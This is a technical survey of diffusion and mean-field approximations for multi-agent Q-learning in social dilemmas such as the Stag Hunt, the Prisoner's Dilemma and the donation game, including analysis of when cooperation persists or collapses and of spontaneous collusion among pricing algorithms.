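# Diffusion approximations of learning dynamics as predictors of lasting cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

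## What lasting cooperation means and what a diffusion approximation is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-making programs, or agents, in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives, which depend on its own actions and on those of the other agents, which are also learning. Much of the research concerns social dilemmas, which *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) defines as situations where every actor has a reason to behave selfishly although all would be better off if all cooperated. Whether a group of learners ends up cooperating depends partly on chance. A run is one complete training of a group from one random seed (the number that fixes all the random draws), and two runs that differ only in their seed can end in opposite outcomes.

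A diffusion approximation replaces a long series of small random learning updates with a smooth average motion plus continuous random noise. Researchers can then use standard formulas to estimate how long the learners stay near an outcome and what share of their time they spend there. Mathematical psychologists worked out much of the method in the late 1960s for models of human and animal learning.

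### Two games

The smallest social dilemmas have two players and two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D). Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S and the defector T. The letters stand for reward, punishment, sucker and temptation.

The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S in the Prisoner's Dilemma and R > T > P > S in the Stag Hunt. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) describes the difference in terms of greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T > R), and fear, the risk of being the only one who cooperates (S < P). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, but the Stag Hunt has only fear.

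A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply is to match the other player, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a Stag Hunt with (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 2, 1). Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 2; against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1.

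*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma that condition their choice on the previous round. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, but for some payoffs and settings, this memory also makes a cooperative strategy called win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium. A player using it cooperates after both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. Like agents in a one-shot Stag Hunt, these agents can settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

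### How one agent learns, and how two runs part

In Q-learning an agent keeps a Q-value for each action, a running estimate of the reward that follows from it. The agent usually takes the action with the higher Q-value. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random instead, so with two actions it takes the less favoured one with probability ε/2. After collecting a batch of B interactions, the agent updates each action *a* that occurs in the batch:

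$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[\bar r(a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\right]$$

Here $\bar r(a)$ is the average reward for action *a* in the batch, and the discount factor γ is the weight on future rewards. Agents with memory keep a separate Q-value for each action in each situation they can observe.

The bracket is the error of the old estimate, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error that the agent adds to the estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new sample. After 22 updates, the original estimate contributes less than a tenth of the current one. An agent with a constant α therefore never finishes learning, and its estimates keep fluctuating with random variation in recent samples. A larger B makes each update less noisy because it averages over more interactions.

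An agent's preferred action depends only on the sign of the value gap, Q(C) − Q(D). For example, two agents play the Stag Hunt above with α = 0.1, ε = 0.1, B = 1 and γ = 0. Both start with Q(C) = 0.9 and Q(D) = 0.85, so both slightly prefer cooperation. In run 1, neither agent happens to defect. In run 2, the second agent explores and defects in the first round, then both agents follow their preferences.

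| Updates made | Value gap in run 1 (both agents) | Value gap in run 2 (first agent) | Value gap in run 2 (second agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.360 | −0.040 | −0.065 |
| 2 | 0.639 | −0.055 | −0.069 |
| 3 | 0.890 | −0.069 | −0.072 |

In run 2 the first agent cooperates and the second defects. The first earns 0, which lowers its Q(C) from 0.9 to 0.81, and the second earns 2, which raises its Q(D) from 0.85 to 0.965. Both agents now prefer defection, and from the second round on both earn 1, which widens the gap between Q(D) and Q(C) a little each time. The probability that a run starts this way, with exactly one agent defecting in the first round, is 0.095.

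With B = 64, the same start would almost never lead to defection. About three of the partner's 64 actions would be exploratory defections, so cooperation would still earn about 3.8 on average and the gap would rise. Run 2 can also return to cooperation. If both agents explore cooperation in the fourth round, which has a probability of 0.0025, each earns 4 and both gaps turn positive again. Outcomes that can last a long time without being permanent are called metastable.

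### Three measures that can disagree

"Persistence of cooperation" can mean three different quantities. The first is the share of runs still cooperating after a fixed number of updates, measured across many groups trained from different seeds. This share depends on where the groups started and when training stopped. The second is the mean time until collapse, which is the average number of updates before groups that start in cooperation leave it. The third is the long-run share of time a group spends cooperating, measured over a run long enough that the starting point no longer matters. It depends on both how long cooperation lasts and how quickly it returns after a collapse.

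An example from Izquierdo and colleagues shows how much the three can differ. Two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and repeat actions whose payoff exceeds a fixed aspiration level. Both start out cooperating with probability 0.9. If they never make mistakes, about 70% of runs lock into mutual cooperation and the rest into mutual defection. If each player occasionally carries out the wrong action, their simulations suggest that mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning the only one that keeps a positive long-run probability as mistakes become ever rarer.

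This happens because a single mistaken defection is enough to pull the pair away from mutual cooperation. Near mutual defection, a single mistaken act of cooperation drives the pair even closer to defection, and only a simultaneous mistake by both can free them. So although 70% of runs end in cooperation when there are no mistakes, the long-run share of time spent cooperating tends to zero as mistakes become rare. Pairs that have locked into cooperation take longer on average to collapse as mistakes become rarer, because they need a mistake to get out.

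The right measure depends on the use. Meylahn and Schäfer are interested in pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high together, which harms customers. They argue for the long-run share of time spent cooperating, because the harm depends on how long high prices apply and because algorithms in real markets probably have to keep exploring.

That share is also the hardest of the three to observe. For each setting, Meylahn and Schäfer started ten groups from very different Q-values and let them play for 200 million periods. They treated a setting as settled only if the shares of time spent in each of the main strategy pairs differed by less than 0.05 across all ten groups. In some settings the groups still disagreed at the end, and in others they switched between pairs so slowly that even similar shares could be misleading. The long-run share is well defined only if there is a unique stationary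 distribution, meaning a distribution over states that stays the same as learning continues. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that, for small enough α, the learners keep returning to a certain set of strategy pairs. The simulations support the conjecture that the learners have a unique stationary distribution, but it has not been proved.

### Drift plus noise

A Wiener process is a mathematical model of random motion along a continuous path. Its movement over any stretch of time follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the stretch, and movements over non-overlapping stretches are independent. The typical distance from the start therefore grows with the square root of time, from about 1 after one unit of time to about 10 after a hundred.

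A diffusion approximation describes a learner's state, for instance the value gap *z*, by combining such a process with an average motion:

$$dz_t = \mu(z_t)\,dt + \sigma(z_t)\,dW_t$$

Here μ is the drift, the average change per unit of time given the current state, σ sets the size of the noise, and W is a Wiener process. Over a short time *h*, the gap changes by μ*h* plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ√*h*. Geng and colleagues write the same equation for the Q-values of all agents at once, with a covariance matrix in place of σ². They find that the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the noise.

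A diffusion approximation is justified because many small, nearly independent updates add up to a roughly Gaussian change, whatever the distribution of each update. The approximation keeps only the mean and variance of each update. This is usually enough to describe typical fluctuations, but a collapse of cooperation may be a rare event, and rare events can depend on the details that the approximation discards.

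Dropping the noise leaves the mean-field equation, a deterministic equation that describes how the learners change on average. It cannot be used to predict how long cooperation lasts. In a Stag Hunt with little exploration, the drift pulls a positive value gap towards a positive resting point and a negative gap towards a negative one, so a deterministic learner that starts on one side of zero stays there forever. With noise, the gap can cross zero, and we can calculate the average time until it does.

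The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the whole probability distribution of *z* changes over time, rather than following a single path. McKane, in *Stochastic Processes*, says it resembles a diffusion equation with an extra term for the deterministic part of the motion. Its time-independent solution, if there is one, is the stationary distribution. The probability this distribution assigns to positive gaps is the predicted long-run share of cooperation.

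### Slow learning

The approach belongs to stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that correct an estimate in small steps from noisy data. The mathematical psychologist M. Frank Norman did much to apply it to learning. Models of the time described a subject in a repeated experiment by the probability of choosing one of two responses, which shifted a little after each trial. *Some Convergence Theorems for Stochastic Learning Models with Distance Diminishing Operators* (Norman, 1968) distinguishes two kinds of long-run behaviour. In ergodic models, the starting state eventually stops affecting behaviour, so the long-run share of time spent in different states depends only on the model's settings. Absorbing models end up locked into one of a few final states, and which one they reach can depend on where they started.

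In *A Central Limit Theorem for Families of Stochastic Processes*, Norman and Graham (1968) gave conditions under which the response probability is approximately normally distributed when the learning rate is small and the number of trials is large. In *Slow Learning with Small Drift in Two-Absorbing-Barrier Models*, Norman (1971) noted that a normal distribution becomes useless in models with two absorbing states, because all the probability eventually accumulates at 0 and 1. He replaced the normal distribution with a full diffusion and proved that this approximation holds for a number of trials up to any fixed multiple of 1/θ², where θ is the learning rate. When θ = 0.01, 1/θ² is 10,000 trials.

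The proof of Norman's 1971 theorem requires the average change per trial to be as small as the variance of the change, both of order θ². In the Q-learning model of Geng and colleagues, the average change is of order α and the variance is of order α²/B, so when α is small the average change is much larger than the variance and the theorem does not apply directly.

Norman's 1972 book *Markov Processes and Learning Models* collected the theory, with a part on "Slow Learning" that has separate chapters on large drift, small drift, steady-state behaviour and absorption probabilities. Norman later turned to population genetics, where there was more interest in diffusion approximations and where the share of a gene variant in a population plays the role of the response probability. In 1977, Norman and the mathematician S. N. Ethier derived an explicit bound on the error of such an approximation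 for one genetic model. Norman described explicit bounds that are precise enough to be useful as very rare.

Engineers also used the idea. In *Averaging Methods for the Asymptotic Analysis of Learning and Adaptive Systems*, Kushner and Huang (1980) presented their method as an extension of slow learning to processes with more complex memory. One of their examples was a device that learns how to divide telephone calls between two routes. They showed that its suitably scaled deviations from the balance point converge to a Gaussian diffusion as the learning rate goes to zero. The device has only one balance point, so the result describes fluctuations around a single outcome. Learners in a Stag Hunt have two balance points, and how long cooperation lasts depends on how they move between them. In 2025, Barfuss and colleagues still listed the role of intrinsic noise in collective learning as an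 open question.

### From the update rule to a tested prediction

Applied to a group of learners, the method has five steps.

1. Derive the drift. Average one learning update over the random actions of all agents, given their current Q-values, and find the resting points of the resulting mean-field equation.
2. Derive the noise. Work out the variance and covariance of the same update as functions of α, B and ε.
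3. Compute a long-run share and a switching time. The stationary distribution gives the share of time spent cooperating. The switching time is the expected time for noise to carry the learners from one stable outcome to the other, and it has to be computed in both directions.
4. Check the limits. The formulas assume that some quantities are very small or very large, such as α, 1/B, ε or the number of updates, and the order in which they approach their limits can change the answer. This step is easy to get wrong: Kaniovski, in *On Misapplications of Diffusion Approximations in Birth and Death Processes*, found that diffusion approximations for the long-run behaviour of noisy evolutionary models were "quite often" incorrect.
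5. Test on runs. Train many groups from different seeds and starting points, and compare each prediction with the measure of persistence it is meant to predict. A correct switching time is no evidence for the long-run share unless the time for the return journey is correct as well.

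## Deriving the average motion of the learners

The drift, or average change per unit of time, depends on the learners' current state, so the state has to include everything that affects the next average update. Otherwise, two groups of learners can have the same state but different drifts.

For two Q-learners without memory in a two-action game, the state consists of four numbers, Q(C) and Q(D) for each agent. If the agents remember the previous round, they keep separate Q-values for each of its four possible results, which makes 16 numbers. For some learning rules, it is enough to track each agent's probability of cooperating, or the difference between its Q(C) and Q(D), but this is not enough for standard Q-learning.

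### The expected update

An action's Q-value changes only if the action occurs in the batch. If agent *i* picks action *a* with probability $\pi^i(a)$, a batch of B interactions contains that action with probability $1-(1-\pi^i(a))^B$. Multiplying this probability by the average error gives the mean-field equation that Geng and colleagues use, here for a game without changing states:

$$\frac{dQ^i(a)}{dt} = \alpha\left[1-(1-\pi^i(a))^B\right]\left[\bar R^i(a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^i(a') - Q^i(a)\right]$$

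Here *t* counts batch updates, and $\bar R^i(a)$ is the expected reward for action *a* given the other agent's current action probabilities. The learners are at rest when the second bracket is zero for every agent and action.

The first bracket sets how quickly an agent revises each estimate. With ε = 0.1, an agent picks its less favoured action 5% of the time. If B = 1, the Q-value of that action moves at 5% of the full speed and the Q-value of the favoured action at 95%. If B = 64, the speeds are about 96% and almost 100%. Learners with small batches are therefore slow to correct a wrong estimate of an action they rarely take, and much of the cooperation described below depends on this.

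A differential equation describes the learners well only if the learning rate α is small. The Q-values then barely change over a short series of updates, so these updates are nearly independent draws with the same average. Over 1/α updates, their averages add up to a change of order 1. Their random deviations from the average mostly cancel, leaving a total deviation of order √α, which is roughly a tenth for α = 0.01 and a hundredth for α = 0.0001.

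Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, prove a precise version of this for a broad class of learning algorithms. They make updates *n* times as frequent and each update 1/*n* as large. As *n* grows, the probability that the learners stray more than any chosen distance from the solution of the differential equation falls to zero. The theorem covers any fixed, finite stretch of time, as long as the solution stays where the updates and action probabilities vary smoothly with the Q-values. An ε-greedy agent's action probabilities jump where its two Q-values are equal, so the theorem applies on either side of that boundary but not across it.

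### Why game states must settle first

Many games have a state that changes during play, such as the condition of a shared resource. For agents with memory, the result of the previous round also serves as a state. In both cases, rewards depend on the state, which keeps jumping between separate values however small α is, so a differential equation for the Q-values has to average over these jumps.

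The average is meaningful only if the game runs through its states many times before the learners change noticeably. Suppose a resource collapses whenever someone defects and has a 5% chance of recovering each round, so a collapse lasts 20 rounds on average. With α = 0.001, a Q-value takes about 1,000 updates to move most of the way to a new target, long enough for many collapses and recoveries. With α = 0.1, it takes about ten, so an agent's estimates can change substantially within a single collapse. The agent's average motion then depends on the resource's current state as well as on the Q-values.

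In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen find this separation of speeds in Q-learners that play with their neighbours on a network. When learning rates are small, the game states quickly reach their stationary distribution while the Q-values drift slowly.

Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games*, proves that the learners' path converges to the solution of a differential equation as the learning rate shrinks and the number of updates grows in inverse proportion. To find the drift, or average motion, one holds the learners' parameters fixed, calculates how often each combination of game state, joint action and next state would occur in the long run, and averages the update weighted by those frequencies.

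The proof requires three things:

- The parameters stay within fixed limits, which bounded rewards normally ensure.
- The updates and the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. Plain ε-greedy agents fail this condition because their probabilities jump.
- The game forgets its starting state at some guaranteed minimum rate, whatever the parameters are. Kerzreho notes that a constant rate of exploration across all actions can secure this.

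Kerzreho also bounds the average error over a finite training period. The bound shrinks with the fifth root of the learning rate, so halving the bound requires a learning rate 32 times smaller. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not cover the very long periods over which cooperation might collapse.

### Updating every action or only the chosen one

The commonest error in deriving the drift is to drop the factor for how often an agent chooses each action. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, trace this error through two decades of research. Their agents use Boltzmann exploration, where the probability of cooperating rises smoothly with the value gap *z* = Q(C) − Q(D):

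$$\pi(C) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much the agents explore. At a low temperature, an agent almost always chooses the action with the higher estimated value, even if the difference is small.

In 2003, Tuyls and colleagues derived the first of the two older models, a differential equation for the action probabilities. They implicitly assumed that agents update every Q-value at every step. Kaisers and Tuyls identified the mismatch between this assumption and Q-learning in 2010, but changed the algorithm to fit the model. Their "frequency-adjusted" Q-learning uses larger steps for rarely chosen actions to compensate for updating them less often.

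In the other model, published by Barfuss, Donges and Kurths in 2019, agents interact many times with fixed action probabilities before they update. In an infinitely large batch of these interactions, every action occurs, so every Q-value changes at every update. According to Goll and colleagues, this model matches simulations with batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 interactions but not with much smaller ones. Both models are sound descriptions of modified algorithms, but it is a mistake to apply them to ordinary Q-learning, which updates after every interaction.

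The algebra shows what gets lost. If an agent updates both Q-values at every step, the value gap follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha\left[\bar R(C) - \bar R(D) - z\right]$$

The discounted future value is the same for both actions, so it cancels, and γ has no effect at all. If the agent updates only the action it chose, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha\left[\pi(C)\big(\bar R(C) + \gamma M - Q(C)\big) - \pi(D)\big(\bar R(D) + \gamma M - Q(D)\big)\right]$$

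where *M* is the larger of the two Q-values. Now γ matters, and so do the levels of the Q-values as well as the gap between them. This is why the value gap is not a sufficient state variable for ordinary Q-learning.

The corrected model of Goll and colleagues uses this second form and has the same resting point as the older models. They study a Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for a lone cooperator, 5 for a lone defector and 1 for mutual defection. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the average reward is 3*p* for cooperating and 1 + 4*p* for defecting, so the gap at rest is −(1 + *p*). With τ = 1 and both agents alike, *p* must equal 1/(1 + e^(1+*p*)), which gives *p* ≈ 0.227. All learners settle there within a few hundred steps in the older models, but in the corrected model they may take millions of steps or never settle.

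### Cooperation that lasts for millions of steps

Goll and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning with α = 0.01, τ = 1 and γ = 0.8, with each agent's initial Q-values centred on zero. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down, and after a phase of unequal behaviour the agents began to oscillate indefinitely. In another run, with starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, the agents went straight into the unequal phase and began to oscillate after about 70,000 steps. These are single runs, and the timing varies from run to run.

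The corrected drift explains why cooperation lasts so long. Suppose both agents start with a cooperation probability of 0.9. As they cooperate, Q(C) climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Q(D) hardly changes because the agents rarely defect, and it is still around −0.6 when Q(C) gets close to 15. With a gap of nearly 16, each agent defects about once in six million steps. Q(D) is then far too low, since its correct value against a cooperator is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent can correct it only by defecting, and with α = 0.01 each defection corrects only 1% of the error.

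This cooperation is not a resting point of the drift, because Q(D) keeps rising slowly. Once it nearly equals Q(C), the agents start to defect often. In the corrected model, learners with this symmetric start reach the true resting point after about 40 million steps. (The paper's text gives four billion, but a figure caption gives 40 million, which agrees with a direct calculation from the drift.) Goll and colleagues advise checking all the Q-values before calling an outcome stable, because the action probabilities can look constant while one Q-value is still changing.

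The long cooperative phases also depend on the initial Q-values. They disappeared when Goll and colleagues centred these values on 25, the highest value any action could have. With such high estimates, whichever action an agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so the agent soon switches to the other action and neither estimate stays out of date for long.

### Oscillations at high discount factors

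The unequal phase has a similar cause. The agent that starts out slightly less cooperative soon defects almost all the time. Its partner then has target values of 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and cooperates about 27% of the time. The defector's own targets are then about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting. At those values it would sometimes cooperate, but it learns the value of cooperating very slowly because it rarely cooperates.

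When the defector's estimate catches up, it cooperates more, which raises its partner's rewards. The partner's Q(D) rises faster than its Q(C), so the partner's cooperation drops sharply. This lowers the defector's rewards, and its frequently updated Q(D) falls faster than its Q(C), so it cooperates even more. The two agents have swapped roles, and the cycle repeats with a shorter period.

Whether the oscillations last depends on γ. For τ = 1 and α = 0.01, the resting point attracts all learners when γ is below about 0.75. Above that value, the resting point becomes unstable and a stable cycle forms around it. Agents with even slightly different starting probabilities end up in the cycle, while matched agents still approach the resting point. At γ = 0.97, matched agents that start with a cooperation probability of 0.9 keep cooperating for longer than any feasible simulation could run, although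 this cooperative state is not a true resting point of the equations either.

### A cooperative state between two preferences

Slow updating can also create cooperation that the drift sustains. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues study a donation game, where a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. Defecting earns *c* more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the only ordinary resting point for ε-greedy learners is one where both prefer defection. But a second attracting state can exist on the boundary where Q(C) = Q(D).

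This example uses *b* = 2, *c* = 1, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, with two agents that have identical Q-values. At the boundary state, both Q-values are about 1.79. The table shows the drift divided by α near this state, just to either side of the boundary.

| Action both agents prefer | Drift of Q(C) | Drift of Q(D) | Drift of the value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.006 | +0.050 | −0.044 |
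| Defect | −0.090 | −0.754 | +0.664 |

While both agents prefer cooperation, Q(C) is almost correct and barely moves. An occasional exploratory defection usually meets a cooperator and earns 2, so Q(D) rises and the gap shrinks. Once both prefer defection, they mostly earn nothing, and Q(D) drops quickly. Cooperating would also go badly, but the agents seldom try it, so Q(C) falls much more slowly. The gap then becomes positive again. The drift therefore pushes the learners back to the boundary from both sides.

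Since the drift jumps at the boundary, the usual theory of differential equations does not apply there. Geng and colleagues use Filippov's method, which takes a weighted average of the drifts on the two sides so that the gap stays at zero. Each weight is the share of time the learners spend on that side. Here the learners prefer cooperation for 0.664/(0.664 + 0.044), or about 94%, of the time. With the same weights, the average change in the Q-values themselves is also zero, so the state is at rest.

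Such a state exists only if

$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{c/b}$$

For *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the threshold is about ε = 0.29. The learners prefer cooperation 99.5% of the time at ε = 0.01 and about 83% of the time at ε = 0.2. This share approaches one half as ε nears the threshold, and the state disappears above the threshold. With more exploration, agents update both actions at more similar rates, so Q(C) no longer stays high while the agents defect.

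The state the learners reach depends on their initial Q-values. Geng and colleagues show this for matched agents when exploration is very rare. Agents that start out preferring cooperation always end at the boundary state. If agents start out preferring defection, Q(D) falls towards 0, the value of mutual defection here. If their initial Q(C) is above 0, Q(D) drops below Q(C) and the agents switch to cooperation. For example, agents that start with Q(D) = 3 end up cooperating if their initial Q(C) is 0.5, but keep defecting if it is −0.5.

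The older models could not have predicted this state. If the agents updated both Q-values at every step, the gap would follow *dz/dt* = α(−*c* − *z*), so it would fall past zero and settle at −*c*, whatever the exploration rate.

### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza found the same mechanism while studying whether pricing algorithms can collude without being designed to. In their game, two players each have 2 dollars and can invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Investing costs a player a net 2 − *g* and gives the other player *g*, so the game is a donation game with *b* = *g* and *c* = 2 − *g*, plus a constant payment of 2. Their threshold, ε < 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*), is the same formula as that of Geng and colleagues. For *g* = 1.8 it is about 0.67, far above the exploration rates usual in such studies, which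 are 0.1 or less.

They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. In a simulated run it appears as a cycle:

1. Both agents cooperate. Exploratory defections pay well, so each agent's Q(D) slowly rises.
2. One agent starts to prefer defection. The other now earns much less from cooperating and soon switches too.
3. Mutual defection pays badly, and Q(D) falls for both agents. Each agent's Q(C) stays close to the value of mutual cooperation, because neither agent tries cooperating often enough to learn that it would now be exploited.
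4. Both return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

The agents' estimates move together because each agent's rewards depend on what the other does. The agents explore independently and have no memory of past rounds, so they are not following a punishment strategy. As the learning rates approach zero, the cycle shrinks to the single boundary state.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated 100 runs of 100,000 rounds for each of 11 values of *g*, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The agents learned mutual defection only when *g* was low. For larger *g* they cooperated most of the time, and the predicted share of time spent cooperating closely matches the simulations.

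The derivation assumes that the two agents always have identical Q-values, but the values differ as soon as one agent explores and the other does not. Without this assumption, the equations can be chaotic, so tiny differences in starting values grow rapidly. Banchio and Mantegazza report that the learners still stay near a similar state.

Banchio and Mantegazza's remedy is to make agents learn about all actions at the same rate. An agent can do this by working out what the other action would have earned, or by dividing each update by the probability of the chosen action. They prove that, if the players keep trying all their actions, an agent that does this learns its dominant strategy, the action that is best whatever the others do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that action is defection, so the correction removes cooperation. This is desirable when cooperating means charging customers high prices,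 but not when the goal of training is cooperation.

### When exploration helps cooperation

Exploration undermines cooperation in the donation game by exposing a wrong estimate, but it can support cooperation when cooperating is actually beneficial. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study actor-critic learners in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. Each agent has an actor that stores its action probabilities and a critic that estimates the value of each action. The derivation separates three speeds, with the game state settling first, the critic next, and the actor changing most slowly.

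For two actions, let *y* be the logarithm of π(C)/π(D), so that a positive *y* means a preference for cooperation. With time measured in units of the actor's learning rate, the drift is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \Delta - \eta y$$

Here Δ is the current difference in value between cooperating and defecting, and η is the strength of exploration. The second term pulls the agent's action probabilities back towards equality. The effect of an old advantage therefore fades over a time of about 1/η, and an agent keeps a strong preference only while the preferred action remains better.

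Geng, Chen and colleagues prove that, without exploration, no outcome in which agents keep mixing their actions can attract the learners, because a set of starting points may stretch or fold but cannot shrink to a point. In a two-state version of Matching Pennies, where one agent wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, the learners moved chaotically at γ = 0.95. Simulated paths followed the equation at first but later diverged from it, even though the actor's learning rate was only 10⁻⁷. A small learning rate therefore does not guarantee that the equation stays accurate over long periods. With η = 0.1, the chaos disappeared and all ten computed trajectories converged to equal probabilities.

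They also studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9. Any defection degrades the environment, and both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. At η = 0.5, the learners can settle into either cooperation or defection, and about half of the possible starting points lead to cooperation. At η = 1.5, the defecting outcome disappears, and every starting point that gives both actions some probability leads to cooperation. Exploration weakens the preference for defection, so the agents cooperate more often. This helps keep the environment from degrading, which makes cooperation more valuable. Too much exploration, as at η = 5.5, also weakens the preference for cooperation.

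### What the drift leaves open

We can use the drift to find the resting points, check which of them attract nearby learners, and map the starting points that lead to each. But the mean-field equation gives a finite duration for cooperation only when the learners are moving slowly through it towards another outcome, as in the runs of Goll and colleagues. Even then, the equation cannot show how much the duration varies between runs. Goll and colleagues suggest adding noise to predict the duration better.

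The learning rate α multiplies the entire right-hand side of the Q-learning equation, so raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the learners move 100 times faster along the same paths to the same outcomes. The equation therefore cannot explain why a larger α might make cooperation collapse sooner relative to the speed of learning.

A pair's starting point also determines its outcome less reliably than the equation implies. Banchio and Mantegazza trained 50 pairs of agents from each point on a grid of initial Q-values, with *g* = 1.8. All the pairs that started where the drift leads to cooperation did cooperate, but so did some that started where it leads to defection. Random variation must have carried those pairs across the dividing line.

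When agents remember one round, the drift can have several stationary points, and Meylahn and Schäfer use it to compare how robust these points are. They calculate the difference between an agent's two Q-values at each point and argue that fluctuations are more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one. This ranks the outcomes by robustness, but estimating how many updates each would last also requires the size of the fluctuations.

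## Deriving the noise that learning rate and batch size create

The size of the fluctuations depends on the learning rate α, the batch size B and the variability of the rewards.

### From single updates to a Wiener process

Let *x* be the learners' state, for instance the list of all their Q-values. A general learning update is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} g(x_n,\omega_j)$$

Here $\omega_j$ stands for everything random in the *j*-th sampled interaction, such as actions and rewards, and *g* is the correction from that interaction alone. Let *f*(*x*) be the mean of *g* and *V*(*x*) the covariance matrix of *g*, which for a single state variable is the variance. Averaging over B independent samples leaves the mean unchanged and divides the covariance by B. One update therefore moves *x* by α*f* on average, with covariance α²*V*/B.

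Now let τ = α*n* be a rescaled time. A short stretch *h* of this time contains *h*/α updates. Their average moves add up to (*h*/α) × α*f* = *hf*. The covariances of independent updates also add up, to (*h*/α) × α²*V*/B = *h*(α/B)*V*. Gaussian noise with this covariance gives the diffusion approximation:

$$dx_\tau = f(x_\tau)\,d\tau + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{B}}\;V(x_\tau)^{1/2}\,dW_\tau$$

If *t* counts updates instead, the same equation has drift α*f* and noise amplitude α*V*^(1/2)/√B.

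In rescaled time, α no longer appears in the drift, and the noise variance is proportional to α/B, the inverse of the number of interactions a learner samples per unit of rescaled time. For example, α = 0.1 with B = 100 produces the same noise as α = 0.01 with B = 10, since both use 1,000 interactions per unit. Raising α tenfold at a fixed B makes the variance ten times larger, so a larger α can end cooperation sooner even after accounting for faster learning, an effect that could not be explained by the mean-field equation.

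By the central limit theorem, the many small updates add up to roughly Gaussian noise, which is why a Wiener process can replace them. This requires three things:

- Many updates must fit into a stretch of time so short that *f* and *V* hardly change. This is possible only if α is small.
- The corrections must have a finite variance. Table-based learners with bounded rewards satisfy this, but *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that models of supervised learning often use heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values are much more common.
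- Any dependence between updates must fade quickly compared with the speed of learning.

The noise also shrinks if B grows while α stays fixed. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) uses this approach for agents that observe a finite number of their opponent's moves between updates. The learning equations become deterministic as the batch size goes to infinity, but random fluctuations remain at any finite size. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) expands the learning equations in powers of 1/√B. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), the fluctuations shrink as 1/√B, but the theory does not apply at B = 1. The small-α derivation does cover B = 1 because it averages across updates instead of within a batch.

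### Samples that depend on one another

An agent that learns during play gets its samples in sequence, and each situation affects the next, so the covariance of a single update is the wrong measure of noise. In *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise*, Forzo, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues (2026) derive the correct measure for a learner that estimates the future reward of each situation under a fixed policy. The estimate is a weighted sum of the situation's features, and learning adjusts the weights.

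In their equation, a long-run covariance replaces *V*:

$$\Gamma = V_0 + \sum_{m\ge 1}\left(V_m + V_m^{\top}\right)$$

*V*₀ is the covariance of the noise in one update, and *V*ₘ is the covariance between the noise in one update and the noise *m* updates later. If the samples are independent, only *V*₀ remains. Positive correlations usually increase the noise, and negative ones can reduce it.

In the earlier example, the resource collapses after any defection and has a 5% chance of recovery. If two agents prefer cooperation and ε = 0.1, at least one defects in 9.75% of rounds. The correlation between the resource's condition now and *m* rounds later is then 0.8525ᵐ. Summing over all *m* multiplies the variance of this source of noise by 1.8525/0.1475, or about 12.6. Treating the rounds as independent would therefore make the standard deviation about 3.5 times too small.

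The proof splits the correlated noise into two parts. Let *u*(*z*) be the expected sum of current and future deviations from the average correction, given that the learner now observes *z*. The noise in one update equals *u*(now) − *u*(next), plus a random term whose mean is zero given the past. Over many updates, the differences cancel except for the first and last terms, so their sum stays bounded. The random terms accumulate much as independent draws would, and Γ is their covariance.

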